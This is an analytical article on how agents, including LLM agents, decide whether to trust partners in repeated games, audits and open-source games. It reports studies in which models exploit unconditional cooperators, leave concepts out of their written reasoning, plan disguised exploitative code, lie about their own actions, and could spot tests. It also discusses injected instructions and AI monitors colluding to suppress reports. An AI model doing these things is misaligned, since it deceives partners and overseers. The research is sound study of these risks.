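Suppose a receiver plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and its partner follows one of four rules. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and a defector never does. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the receiver's previous action. A permanent retaliator cooperates until the receiver defects, then defects in every later round. The receiver cooperates (C) in every round except the third, when it defects (D).

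| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | C | C | D | C | C |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat player | C | C | C | D | C |
| Permanent retaliator | C | C | C | D | D |
| Defector | D | D | D | D | D |

The first round is enough to identify the defector. The other three partners would look the same for as long as the receiver cooperated, even over a hundred rounds. Once the receiver defects, round 4 separates the unconditional cooperator from the two that retaliate, and round 5 separates those two from each other.

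The receiver can lose points by testing a partner this way. Steady cooperation would have earned it 9 points over rounds 3 to 5. With the test, it earns 11 against the unconditional cooperator, 8 against the tit-for-tat player and 5 against the permanent retaliator. The retaliator also never cooperates again, so the receiver can earn at most 1 point per round from then on.

A partner could save the receiver the test by writing "I will cooperate until you defect, and never again after that." This message describes future rounds, which a record of past actions cannot do. However, an unconditional cooperator also gains if the receiver believes the message, because the threat protects it from exploitation. So does a partner that plans to defect in the next round and wants the receiver to cooperate until then. The message is therefore not self-signaling in Farrell and Rabin's sense, since senders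 want the receiver to believe it whether or not it is true.

Earlier rounds may also not reveal how an agent will act at the end of a game. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude and GPT-5.2 had similar overall cooperation rates, at 56.7% and 54.4% of rounds. But in the last round against generous partners, which rewarded cooperation and were lenient towards defection, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. A partner could have asked GPT-5.2 beforehand what it planned to do in round 20, although GPT-5.2 would have had a reason to hide its plan.

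### Inferring a strategy from play

Software can match a record of play to a known strategy. For *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues generated games between programs that each followed one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last action after a good result and switches after a bad one. They then trained several classifiers to recognise the rules. When 5% of the programs' actions were random errors, the best classifier, a neural network that processes the rounds in order, was about 94% accurate.

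Huynh and colleagues then applied the classifier to ten-round games between LLM agents, keeping only the cases where it gave one strategy a probability above 90%. GPT-4o's play most often matched win-stay, lose-shift (34.1%) and unconditional cooperation (26.4%). Mistral Large's play was spread fairly evenly across all four strategies. The results for Llama 3.1 405B are less clear, because the results section lists win-stay, lose-shift as its most common strategy (46.5%), but the conclusion describes the model as frequently defecting.

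The 94% figure applies to programs that actually followed one of the four rules. LLM agents may follow none of them, or several rules may fit their play equally well. If a partner means to cooperate throughout but defects by mistake 5% of the time, there is a 63% chance that it makes no mistakes in the first nine rounds. A tit-for-tat player then has no defection to retaliate against, and its record looks like an unconditional cooperator's. Huynh and colleagues recognise that short records can fit several strategies, and they used additional rules to assign every matching label.

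Agents can also learn to infer a partner's strategy while playing. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models by trial and error on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. These were not language models, and they exchanged no text. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen programs, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners had to work out from play which kind of opponent they faced.

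They ended up cooperating with each other. To trace how this happened, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. An agent trained only against the programs learned to recognise its opponent's behaviour during a game and adapt to it. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner while taking a larger share. For example, with the payoffs above, an agent that answers steady cooperation by cooperating three times in four earns 3.5 points per round. Its partner earns 2.25, still better than the 1 point from mutual defection. Finally, the researchers matched two extortionate agents. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthened the effect.

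In two control experiments, the learners ended in mutual defection. One removed the varied programs. The other labelled each learner's opponent as a particular program or as another learner. The label for another learner gave only its type, not its plan. With labels, learners no longer had to adapt to their opponents during the game, and this adaptation was what had allowed them to push each other towards cooperation. The experiment did not test whether a different kind of accurate information, such as a partner's truthful statement that it will retaliate, would have the same effect.

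### Recognising a cooperator can invite exploitation

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested agent gains by exploiting any cooperator it recognises. It can also gain this way in a repeated game if the cooperator never retaliates. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked this process in the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model from 2025. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five programs, which were the four in the table above and one that chose at random.

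Each prompt listed the payoffs (again 5, 3, 1 and 0) and up to ten previous rounds, and stated a 70% chance that the game would continue. Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked the model for the action that best served its long-run interest, without naming the opponent's rule. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about which rule the opponent followed and one about what the model would do. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They also deleted sentences one at a time to see which ones affected the rest of the reasoning.

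In one game against the unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It earned 136 points and its opponent earned 21. Steady cooperation would have earned them 90 each. In round 14 of another game, the model hesitated until it concluded that the opponent had cooperated whatever the model did. Within about five sentences, the probability of defection rose sharply and stayed high. The table shows the average probabilities at the end of the model's reasoning.

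| Opponent | Probability given to the correct rule, rounds 1–10 and 21–30 | Probability of defecting, rounds 1–10 and 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.65, then 1.00 | 0.60, then 0.98 |
| Tit-for-tat player | 0.56, then 0.43 | 0.55, then 0.73 |
| Permanent retaliator | Between 0.18 and 0.29 throughout | 0.63, then 0.93 |
| Random player | 0.08, then 0.39 | 0.75, then 0.93 |

Recognizing the unconditional cooperator more accurately led the model to exploit it more. When the model defected against the tit-for-tat player, that player defected in return, and the model increasingly mistook it for an unconditional defector. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about the tit-for-tat player, it had identified the player correctly earlier in the same chain of thought. A message such as "I defected because you did, and I will cooperate again when you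 do" might have corrected the mistake, but the opponents could not send messages.

The model exploited unconditional cooperators partly because it was asked to serve its own long-run interest, and defecting against them does that. Other models may respond differently. In the study by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners in the last round, when they could no longer retaliate.

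A cooperator facing a self-interested partner therefore needs that partner to believe it would retaliate. With a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points from either an unconditional cooperator or a permanent retaliator. Always defecting earns 5/0.3, or about 16.7, from the first and 5 + 0.7/0.3, or about 7.3, from the second. Let q be the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator and 1 − q the probability that it is a permanent retaliator. Of these two courses, defecting pays more when

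16.7q + 7.3(1 − q) > 10,

which holds when q is above 2/7, or about 29%. The receiver must be more than 71% sure that its partner would retaliate before steady cooperation is the better choice. A record of mutual cooperation can't provide that confidence, because both partners produce the same one. Evidence that the partner had retaliated against somebody else could.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found signs that the written reasoning left things out. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a model is close to producing from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In one round, the lens detected "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote it. In 73.9% of rounds across all the games, words in the "exploit" family appeared among the lens's top 20 candidates but never in the written reasoning. The figure was 70.6% for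 words about punishment and retaliation, but only 2.4% for words about reciprocity, which the model usually wrote out.

These figures don't show that the model was hiding a plan to exploit its opponent. The same words could reflect a fear of being exploited, and a word can easily enter a list of 20 candidates at some point in a long chain of thought. The "exploit" family appeared in 22.7% of reasoning segments against the unconditional cooperator and 13.9% against the defector, so its appearance wasn't purely random. But the researchers did not test whether removing the concept changed the model's action. If such unwritten concepts affect decisions, even a peer that could read the whole chain of thought would miss part of the explanation.

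### Longer records can make cooperation worse

A longer record gives a receiver more evidence, but LLM agents do not always use it well. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in four games. Two or three agents running on the same model played for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 previous rounds. After every round, the game had a 99% chance of continuing, and the prompts told agents to aim for long-term rewards.

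The researchers found that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it could see two previous rounds and 9.5% when it could see 80. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models stayed at or very near 100%, while GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1% to 20.6% and Mistral-7B's from 96.9% to 85.3%. Some of the 18 reductions were small, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game.

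The content of the history appears to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. The agents had not necessarily misjudged their partners before, since the real histories contained defections. But the result shows that a false record can mislead a receiver that relies on it.

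Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning did the most harm to Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated 6.9% of the time with a chain of thought and 100% without one. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents that reason in writing use more of the text to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. As histories grew, the agents used fewer words about trust and sustaining cooperation, while their use of words about risk and betrayal stayed about the same.

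The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning that focused on future benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which it was not trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general rather than to weigh a record better. If it cooperates whatever its partner has done, it would be easy to exploit.

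### Reports about third parties

When agents rarely meet the same partner twice, they have no record of their own of a partner's past actions and may have to rely on reports from others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports in a donation game. In each round, one agent in a pair could give its partner a benefit, b, at a smaller cost, c, to itself. The two then switched roles and moved on to new partners, and no pair ever met again. With gossip enabled, the recipient published a message about the donor for everyone to read, in a tone it chose from a range between praise and harsh criticism.

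If every donor helps only recipients with good reports, an agent that gives now can expect to receive b in the next round. Giving is worthwhile if γb ≥ c, where γ is the weight the agent places on the next round. If the benefit is five times the cost, for example, γ must be at least 0.2. The calculation assumes that recipients report truthfully. In another equilibrium, all agents ignore the reports and never give.

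Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight models (counting two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1 separately) and told the agents it would continue indefinitely. Without gossip, six models never gave, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36%. With gossip, giving rates ranged from 60% for Gemini to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode.

The prompts told agents in the gossip condition that others would read about their behaviour, and this warning alone may account for part of the increase. Two other results suggest it was not the only cause. In games with a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, as theory predicts for self-interested agents. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit whose meaning the agents had not agreed on, cooperation fell sharply.

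Agents occasionally spread false or misleading gossip without being told to, praising defectors or criticising cooperators. In a harder test, the researchers added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers, because they compared the reports with their own experience and gave less to agents that had repeatedly defected. In another version, donors could report on their own actions. The strong reasoning models mostly gave and reported it honestly. Weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their own payoffs.

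A false report about a past action is easier to expose than a false statement of intent, because someone else saw the action. In this game, the recipient knows whether the donor gave, but nobody else can observe whether an agent that writes "I plan to cooperate next time" means it.

### Weighing words against actions

De Melo and colleagues measured how strongly a partner's description and its actions each affect LLM agents. Before each game, they described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. The partner then followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy, regardless of its label. The three newer models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners labelled cooperative and 41.5% with those labelled competitive. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

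Effect sizes measure how much of the variation in cooperation each factor explains once the others are set aside. They were 0.844 for the partner's strategy and 0.252 for its label. Among the older models, GPT-4o relied on the label almost as much as on the strategy (0.660 and 0.717). The comparison somewhat favours actions, because an agent read the label once but saw up to 19 rounds of play before its last choice. The label was also a third party's description, not the partner's own reasoning. A picture of the partner's face after each round was closer to the partner's own words, and might show regret after the partner had exploited the agent. These expressions had no significant overall effect on the newer models.

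A receiver can also combine a partner's promise with its record. In the stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, the receiver needs to be 87.5% sure that its partner will cooperate before cooperating itself. If it starts at 50%, a promise made by 90% of cooperators and 30% of non-cooperators raises the probability to only 75%. A record of cooperating in the early rounds, which all cooperators and 30% of non-cooperators have in this example, would raise it from 50% to 77%, so neither is enough on its own.

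If non-cooperators choose their words and early actions independently, only 9% of them both promise cooperation and cooperate early. A partner that does both is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.09), or 91%, likely to be a cooperator, which is enough. But an exploiter that plans ahead will do both, because both serve the same purpose. If the same 30% of non-cooperators do both, the probability is only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and the early cooperation adds nothing to the promise. The receiver would learn more from someone who saw how the partner behaved when it had no reason to impress anyone.

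Actions are therefore better evidence than words when a situation has already come up several times and the partner's incentives have not changed. The agents' behaviour in the study by de Melo and colleagues is consistent with this, although it shows what influenced them and not how accurately they judged. The case for words is mainly inferred from what records leave out. Only words are available at a first meeting, and only words can describe how a partner will respond to a first defection or act in the last round. These are also the situations in which a partner gains most from a false statement, and none of the experiments above varied a partner's stated plan separately from its record to measure how much the plan helps.

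## Strategies that are published and carried out as written

An agent can't misstate its plan if the text its peers read is also the rule that produces its action. In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs an action. A player can still submit a program that defects, but it can't show its opponent a different program from the one it runs.

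### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

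Suppose both players submit CliqueBot in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The codes match, so both cooperate and earn 3. If one player switches to any other program, the codes differ and CliqueBot defects, so that player earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, which can't happen when self-interested players choose their actions directly.

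This arrangement is fragile because CliqueBot compares the programs' text rather than their behavior. If one developer names a variable "partner" and another names it "opponent", their programs will defect against each other even though both would otherwise behave identically. Developers would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, then had pairs of independently written programs play ten 20-round games. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. However, the prompts also suggested fallback rules such as tit-for-tat, and none of the programs was written to exploit the others. An exploiter could copy most of a cooperator's code and change the line that chooses the action.

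### Cooperating if the other program would

A more flexible program would cooperate if and only if the other program would cooperate with it. When two such programs, A and B, meet, mutual cooperation satisfies both rules, but so does mutual defection. Neither program can determine its action just by running the other, because A would run B, which would run A, and so on without end.

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program devised by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), uses mathematical proof instead. It searches all formal proofs up to a set length and cooperates if it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

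DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This seems impossible, since each copy needs a proof that the other will find a proof, but Duclaux and colleagues explain why it happens.

1. If a short enough proof of S exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true.
2. The proof system can verify step 1 from DupocBot's code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
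4. A proof of S therefore exists, and both copies find it if the limit on proof length is high enough.

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule looks more trusting than DupocBot's, because proving "CupodBot defects against its copy" makes that statement true. Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, and Duclaux and colleagues settled the question. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

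Simulation can also work if the chain of programs simulating each other can stop. In Caspar Oesterheld's version (2019), a program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one program in the chain eventually cooperates by chance, on average the tenth, and each earlier program copies that choice, so both players always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation in only 10% of games and earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

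These solutions are hard to apply to arbitrary programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three did not use their opponents' code and played at random.

### How well language models read and write programs

Language models can analyse code that a simple program could not. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. In one version of the test, the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so that the models couldn't infer the answer from a label such as "TitForTat".

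OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code and 84.2% on the disguised code. Reasoning step by step raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. Models did worse on strategies that used random numbers, partly because such a strategy may cooperate for ten rounds by luck.

This test gives the same label to an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player and a permanent retaliator, but a receiver would need to tell them apart. The accuracy figures also combine hits and false alarms, so they don't show how often models judged a strategy cooperative when it would defect.

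Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of the Coin Game, in which taking certain coins gives a player 1 point and deducts 2 from its opponent. Before writing a new program, each agent read the one its opponent had used in the previous stage. The prompts told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to mislead their opponent where this helped.

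GPT-4o classified the programs. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. Even so, the deceptive agents didn't earn much more than their opponents.

The researchers also simulated populations in which the types that earned more became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their score replaced both other types. Publishing code therefore didn't ensure that cooperative agents would prevail.

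An exploitative agent can make its code hard to understand, but it can't leave out the part that does the exploiting. In its private plan, one deceptive agent intended to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It planned to conceal this with a decoy function, innocuous names and a comment claiming that the code was a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The final program had no decoy or comments, and the lines that predicted the opponent's move were visible in the code.

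### Strategies in ordinary language

Glass replaced code with ordinary language. In the open-strategy dictator game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either split them equally with a recipient or take them all. The recipient has no choice. Each player's strategy is a short text, and the dictator's text can make the decision depend on the recipient's text. Claude Opus 4.6 read the rules and both texts, then applied the dictator's text.

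A player values x units at ln(1 + x), so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives each player ln 31, or 3.43. Taking gives the dictator ln 61, or 4.11, and the recipient nothing. Sharing therefore gives the dictator 0.68 less than taking does, and the recipient 3.43 more.

Glass used strategies submitted to the tournaments and others elicited from AI models, but does not name an author for each one. The main tournament had nine strategies, totalling about 500 words. Each strategy played against every other and a copy of itself, and the table shows how often each one gave and received a share.

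| Strategy | Shares with | Gave (of 9) | Received (of 9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those that would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators that refuse to share with selfish strategies | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Those that would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Those that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
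| Anti-exploiter | Those that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Those whose decisions depend on the recipient in a complex way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The meeting between Mirror and Universalizability shows how Claude turned written strategies into payoffs. With Mirror as dictator, Claude had to work out whether Universalizability would share with Mirror. That depended on whether copies of Mirror would share with each other, and each copy would share only if the other would. Claude noticed the circularity and decided that they would share, since strategies that reciprocate, such as tit-for-tat, cooperate with each other. Mirror therefore shared. Universalizability also shared when the roles were reversed, so each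 earned 3.43 twice, or 6.87 in total.

The texts alone didn't determine this result, because copies of Mirror that all took from each other would also have obeyed the rule. If Claude had chosen that reading, both strategies would have taken everything as dictator and received nothing as recipient, earning 4.11 each. Glass defends Claude's choice as what Mirror's writer probably intended.

Conditional strategies did best overall, but not all of them were harmless to cooperators. The cooperation coalition came second even though it exploited four strategies that shared with it (Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence and Generous). It took from them because it counted them as too generous to selfish players, a policy it had stated in its text. Three of the four had conditions for sharing, but these concerned the coalition's general character rather than how it would treat them. Mirror's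 condition was more useful because it concerned how the other player would treat Mirror.

Chivalry took from the coalition because the coalition would have taken from an unconditional cooperator. The coalition, in turn, took from Chivalry because of Chivalry's rule for treating a third player. Each had read the other correctly. Both strategies share with some cooperators and refuse to share with selfish players, but each earned 4.11 from this meeting instead of the 6.87 it would have earned from mutual sharing.

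Glass links these results to *CoopEval*'s finding that stronger reasoning models defect more readily in one-shot games. He argues that the same kind of reasoning leads to conditional cooperation once players can read each other's strategies, so one-shot defection may depend on what players can see as well as on the players themselves. Selfish came last in the tournament, which supports the claim about incentives but doesn't show that models would change their behaviour, because Claude was told to apply other people's rules and had no payoff of its own. A stronger test would let models that defect in the ordinary game write and publish their own strategies.

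The payoffs also meant that players gave up unusually little by cooperating. If each unit had been worth the same however many a player held, the recipient would have gained 30 from sharing and the dictator would have lost 30, so mutual sharing would have been no better than mutual taking.

### Vague texts and texts written to sway the reader

When a language model applies a strategy, the action depends on how the model interprets it. Glass repeated all 81 decisions with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them. All five disputed decisions involved borderline categories, such as whether the Intelligence strategy counted as reciprocal. Claude Fable 5's safety filters also blocked eight decisions involving Chivalry's harmless text, so another model made them.

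A vaguer text, such as "I share with those who deserve it," could cause more disagreement. A model applying Anti-exploiter might well consider this cooperative and share. When the player with the vague strategy is the dictator, the model applying that strategy has to decide who deserves a share, and it could reasonably decide that nobody does. Even though the whole strategy is published, a peer can't predict the action without knowing how the model will read it. Honest players have a reason to be clear, since they lose 3.43 when they are misread as uncooperative, about five times what they lose by sharing with the wrong partner.

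An exploiter could use the ambiguity deliberately. Imagine a reader that shares with every strategy it considers cooperative and takes from the rest. Over two rounds, a cooperator that it classifies correctly earns 6.87. An exploiter that passes as a cooperator but takes when it is the dictator earns 7.55, and one that the reader recognises earns 4.11. If the exploiter passes with probability p, exploiting pays more than cooperating when

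7.55p + 4.11(1 − p) > 6.87,

which requires p to be above about 80%. An ordinary vague text might not succeed that often, because the model reads the same words in both roles. A text containing hidden instructions to the model might.

A commenter on *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an earlier online call for entries, raised this problem, predicting that the best entries would be prompts that made any model favour them whatever the opponent's strategy. The reply was that the organisers check entries by hand and reject clear attempts to inject instructions. Glass's results therefore apply to texts that had passed such a check, and don't show how published strategies would fare in a market where nobody screens them.

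### Seeing only part of a strategy

Agents will often know something about a peer's strategy without having its full text. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They gave each program a probability for each opponent it might be facing. A program cooperated if the probability that it was facing an opponent it would cooperate with reached a threshold, which they called its caution. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed.

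Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how similarly the programs behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold fell to 0.14, or to 0.07 when the signals were based on how similar the programs' code was. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

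A peer may therefore not need to see everything, but these thresholds are for eight simple programs and don't carry over to LLM agents. Some of the outcomes also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supported full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Suppose a player can change what its program does without changing anything its opponent can observe. The opponent then can't respond to the change, so the player can switch to defection without losing the opponent's cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always make such hidden changes, the game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes (those in which neither player randomises) as it would without transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, the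 only such outcome is mutual defection. They give the example of testing a program on sample inputs, which deters exploitation only if the program can't distinguish the tests from real interactions. This is a concern with models that can detect when they are being tested.

Transparency can also help agents cooperate against the people relying on them. For example, two AI monitors might be assigned to report each other's mistakes. Each gains by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. Staying silent is then cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and their employer loses the reports it wanted. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation as a model of such collusion. They conclude that designers of oversight systems should control how much agents can learn about each other, because the conditions that let well-meaning agents cooperate would also let colluding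 agents do so. Their experiments don't measure harm to outsiders, since the payoffs include only the two players.

Seeing a partner's action has different effects from reading its strategy. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, simulated evolving populations in which each player had some chance of seeing its partner's choice before making its own. Visibility reduced cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but increased it in a repeated coordination game, where a player that sees its partner's choice can choose the action that fits. *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* (2023) cites experiments in which macaques and capuchins coordinated better in a stag hunt when they could see each other's choices.

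In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that sees its partner cooperate can exploit it, and the partner can't respond until the next round. A published conditional strategy removes this advantage because it responds to the other player's rule before either acts. DupocBot, for example, doesn't cooperate with a program that would exploit it.

### Why a chain of thought is different

A published program cooperates because its code makes it do so. A chain of thought doesn't bind an agent this way, even if it is usually faithful to the decision. An agent can write "I will cooperate as long as my partner does" and then either keep to it or defect. If agents can always write the same text whatever they go on to do, Duclaux and colleagues' proof applies, and publishing their reasoning gives a self-interested agent no new reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

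That result describes players that choose whatever benefits them most. Current LLM agents may be more predictable. Wang's poker agents, for example, acted on nearly all of the decisions they had written down. A peer can rely on this consistency while it lasts, but an agent could learn to benefit from breaking it while still writing the same reasoning.

Publishing an agent's instructions would bring its interactions closer to an open-source game. The agent would still have to follow them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes departed from its own stated rule in Wang's poker games. A peer would also need to know that the published instructions were the ones in use. In Glass's tournament, the organiser held every text and had the same model apply it, so players could not substitute another. A company that runs its own agent could publish one set of instructions and use a different one. Unless a contract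 or an outside check prevented this, peers would have to take the published instructions on trust.

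## Checking claims and enforcing agreements

An outside check or an enforceable contract can give an agent grounds for trusting a peer that the peer's text alone can't provide. A check compares some of the peer's claims with the facts and penalises false ones. A contract changes what each action earns, so the agent may not need to know the peer's plan.

### When lying stops paying

Bańka and Chudziak designed a check for a trader that needs a risk manager's approval. The exchange has three steps.

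1. The trader proposes a trade and attaches four claims in a fixed format, plus a short explanation in ordinary language. The claims cover whether the trade is a hedge (which offsets an existing risk) or a speculation, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the trader is.
2. The risk manager audits the proposal with probability q. In an audit, it picks B of the four claims at random and compares them with the facts.
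3. The risk manager accepts a proposal that passes the audit and rejects one that fails. If there is no audit, it accepts trades that are comfortably within the limits. Closer to the limits, it rejects any proposal that lacks the required claims.

Consider a trader whose trade breaks the rules. Acceptance is worth V to the trader, and it loses L if an audit exposes a false claim. Let p be the probability of detection, and let F and T be the costs of writing a false and a truthful report. Lying earns (1 − p)V − pL − F on average. A truthful report leads to rejection and earns −T. Lying therefore doesn't pay when

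(1 − p)V − pL − F ≤ −T,

which rearranges to

p(V + L) ≥ V + T − F.

Bańka and Chudziak's version of this condition ends with F − T, which doesn't follow from their payoffs. Under their version, lies that are harder to write would need more auditing to deter. The two versions agree when F and T are equal, as in the examples below.

If V is 10 and L is 20, p must be at least 10/30, or one third. If exactly one of the four claims is false and the checks are always accurate, p = qB/4.

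| Claims checked per audit (B) | Detection probability if every proposal is audited | Share of proposals to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | Not achievable |
| 2 | 50% | At least 67% |
| 3 | 75% | At least 44% |
| 4 | 100% | At least 33% |

One check per audit can't deter this lie, even if the risk manager audits every proposal. A higher penalty could make one check enough. With p at 25%, the condition becomes 0.25(10 + L) ≥ 10, so L must be at least 30. The other three rows all require an average of 4/3 checks per proposal. If each audit also has a fixed cost, checking all four claims in a third of proposals costs the least of these three options.

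A lie that requires several false claims is easier to catch. If two of the four claims are false, a single check finds one of them half the time. One check per audit is then enough if the risk manager audits two thirds of proposals.

The penalty matters because deterring liars takes far less auditing than catching them. In the stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0, a receiver can rely on a cooperative message only if at most about 13% of non-cooperators send it undetected. If all of them lie whatever the risk, audits have to catch 87% of them. But a non-cooperator in that game gains only 1 point by being believed, so with a penalty of 9, any detection probability above 10% removes its reason to lie.

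This works only if the sender has something to lose. Suppose an operator can abandon an agent and start another under a new name, so nobody can collect more than 5 from it. In the trading example, p would then have to be at least 10/15, or two thirds.

### The trading experiment

Bańka and Chudziak tested the design with GPT-4.1 as both trader and risk manager. A simulator generated each case, including the trade's risk, the limits and the trader's true intent. About half the cases were ambiguous, meaning the trade was a hedge that obeyed the rules but came within 8% of the limits. The trader attached its claims and a short text in one condition and submitted only the trade in the other. V was 1, L was 2, and each audit checked all four claims. Each setting covered 1,000 cases.

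With claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of ambiguous trades at every audit level. Without them, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always audited. The share of accepted proposals that broke the rules stayed below 1% at every audit level. The next table shows average welfare in the ambiguous cases, where welfare is the sum of the two agents' payoffs minus the costs of writing and auditing.

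| Proposals audited | Welfare with claims | Welfare without claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.24 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 | 1.48 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| All | 1.54 | −0.07 | 1.61 |

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that partly verifiable claims, backed by the threat of an audit, turn explanations into credible signals. Their results are much stronger evidence for the value of submitting claims than for the value of checking them.

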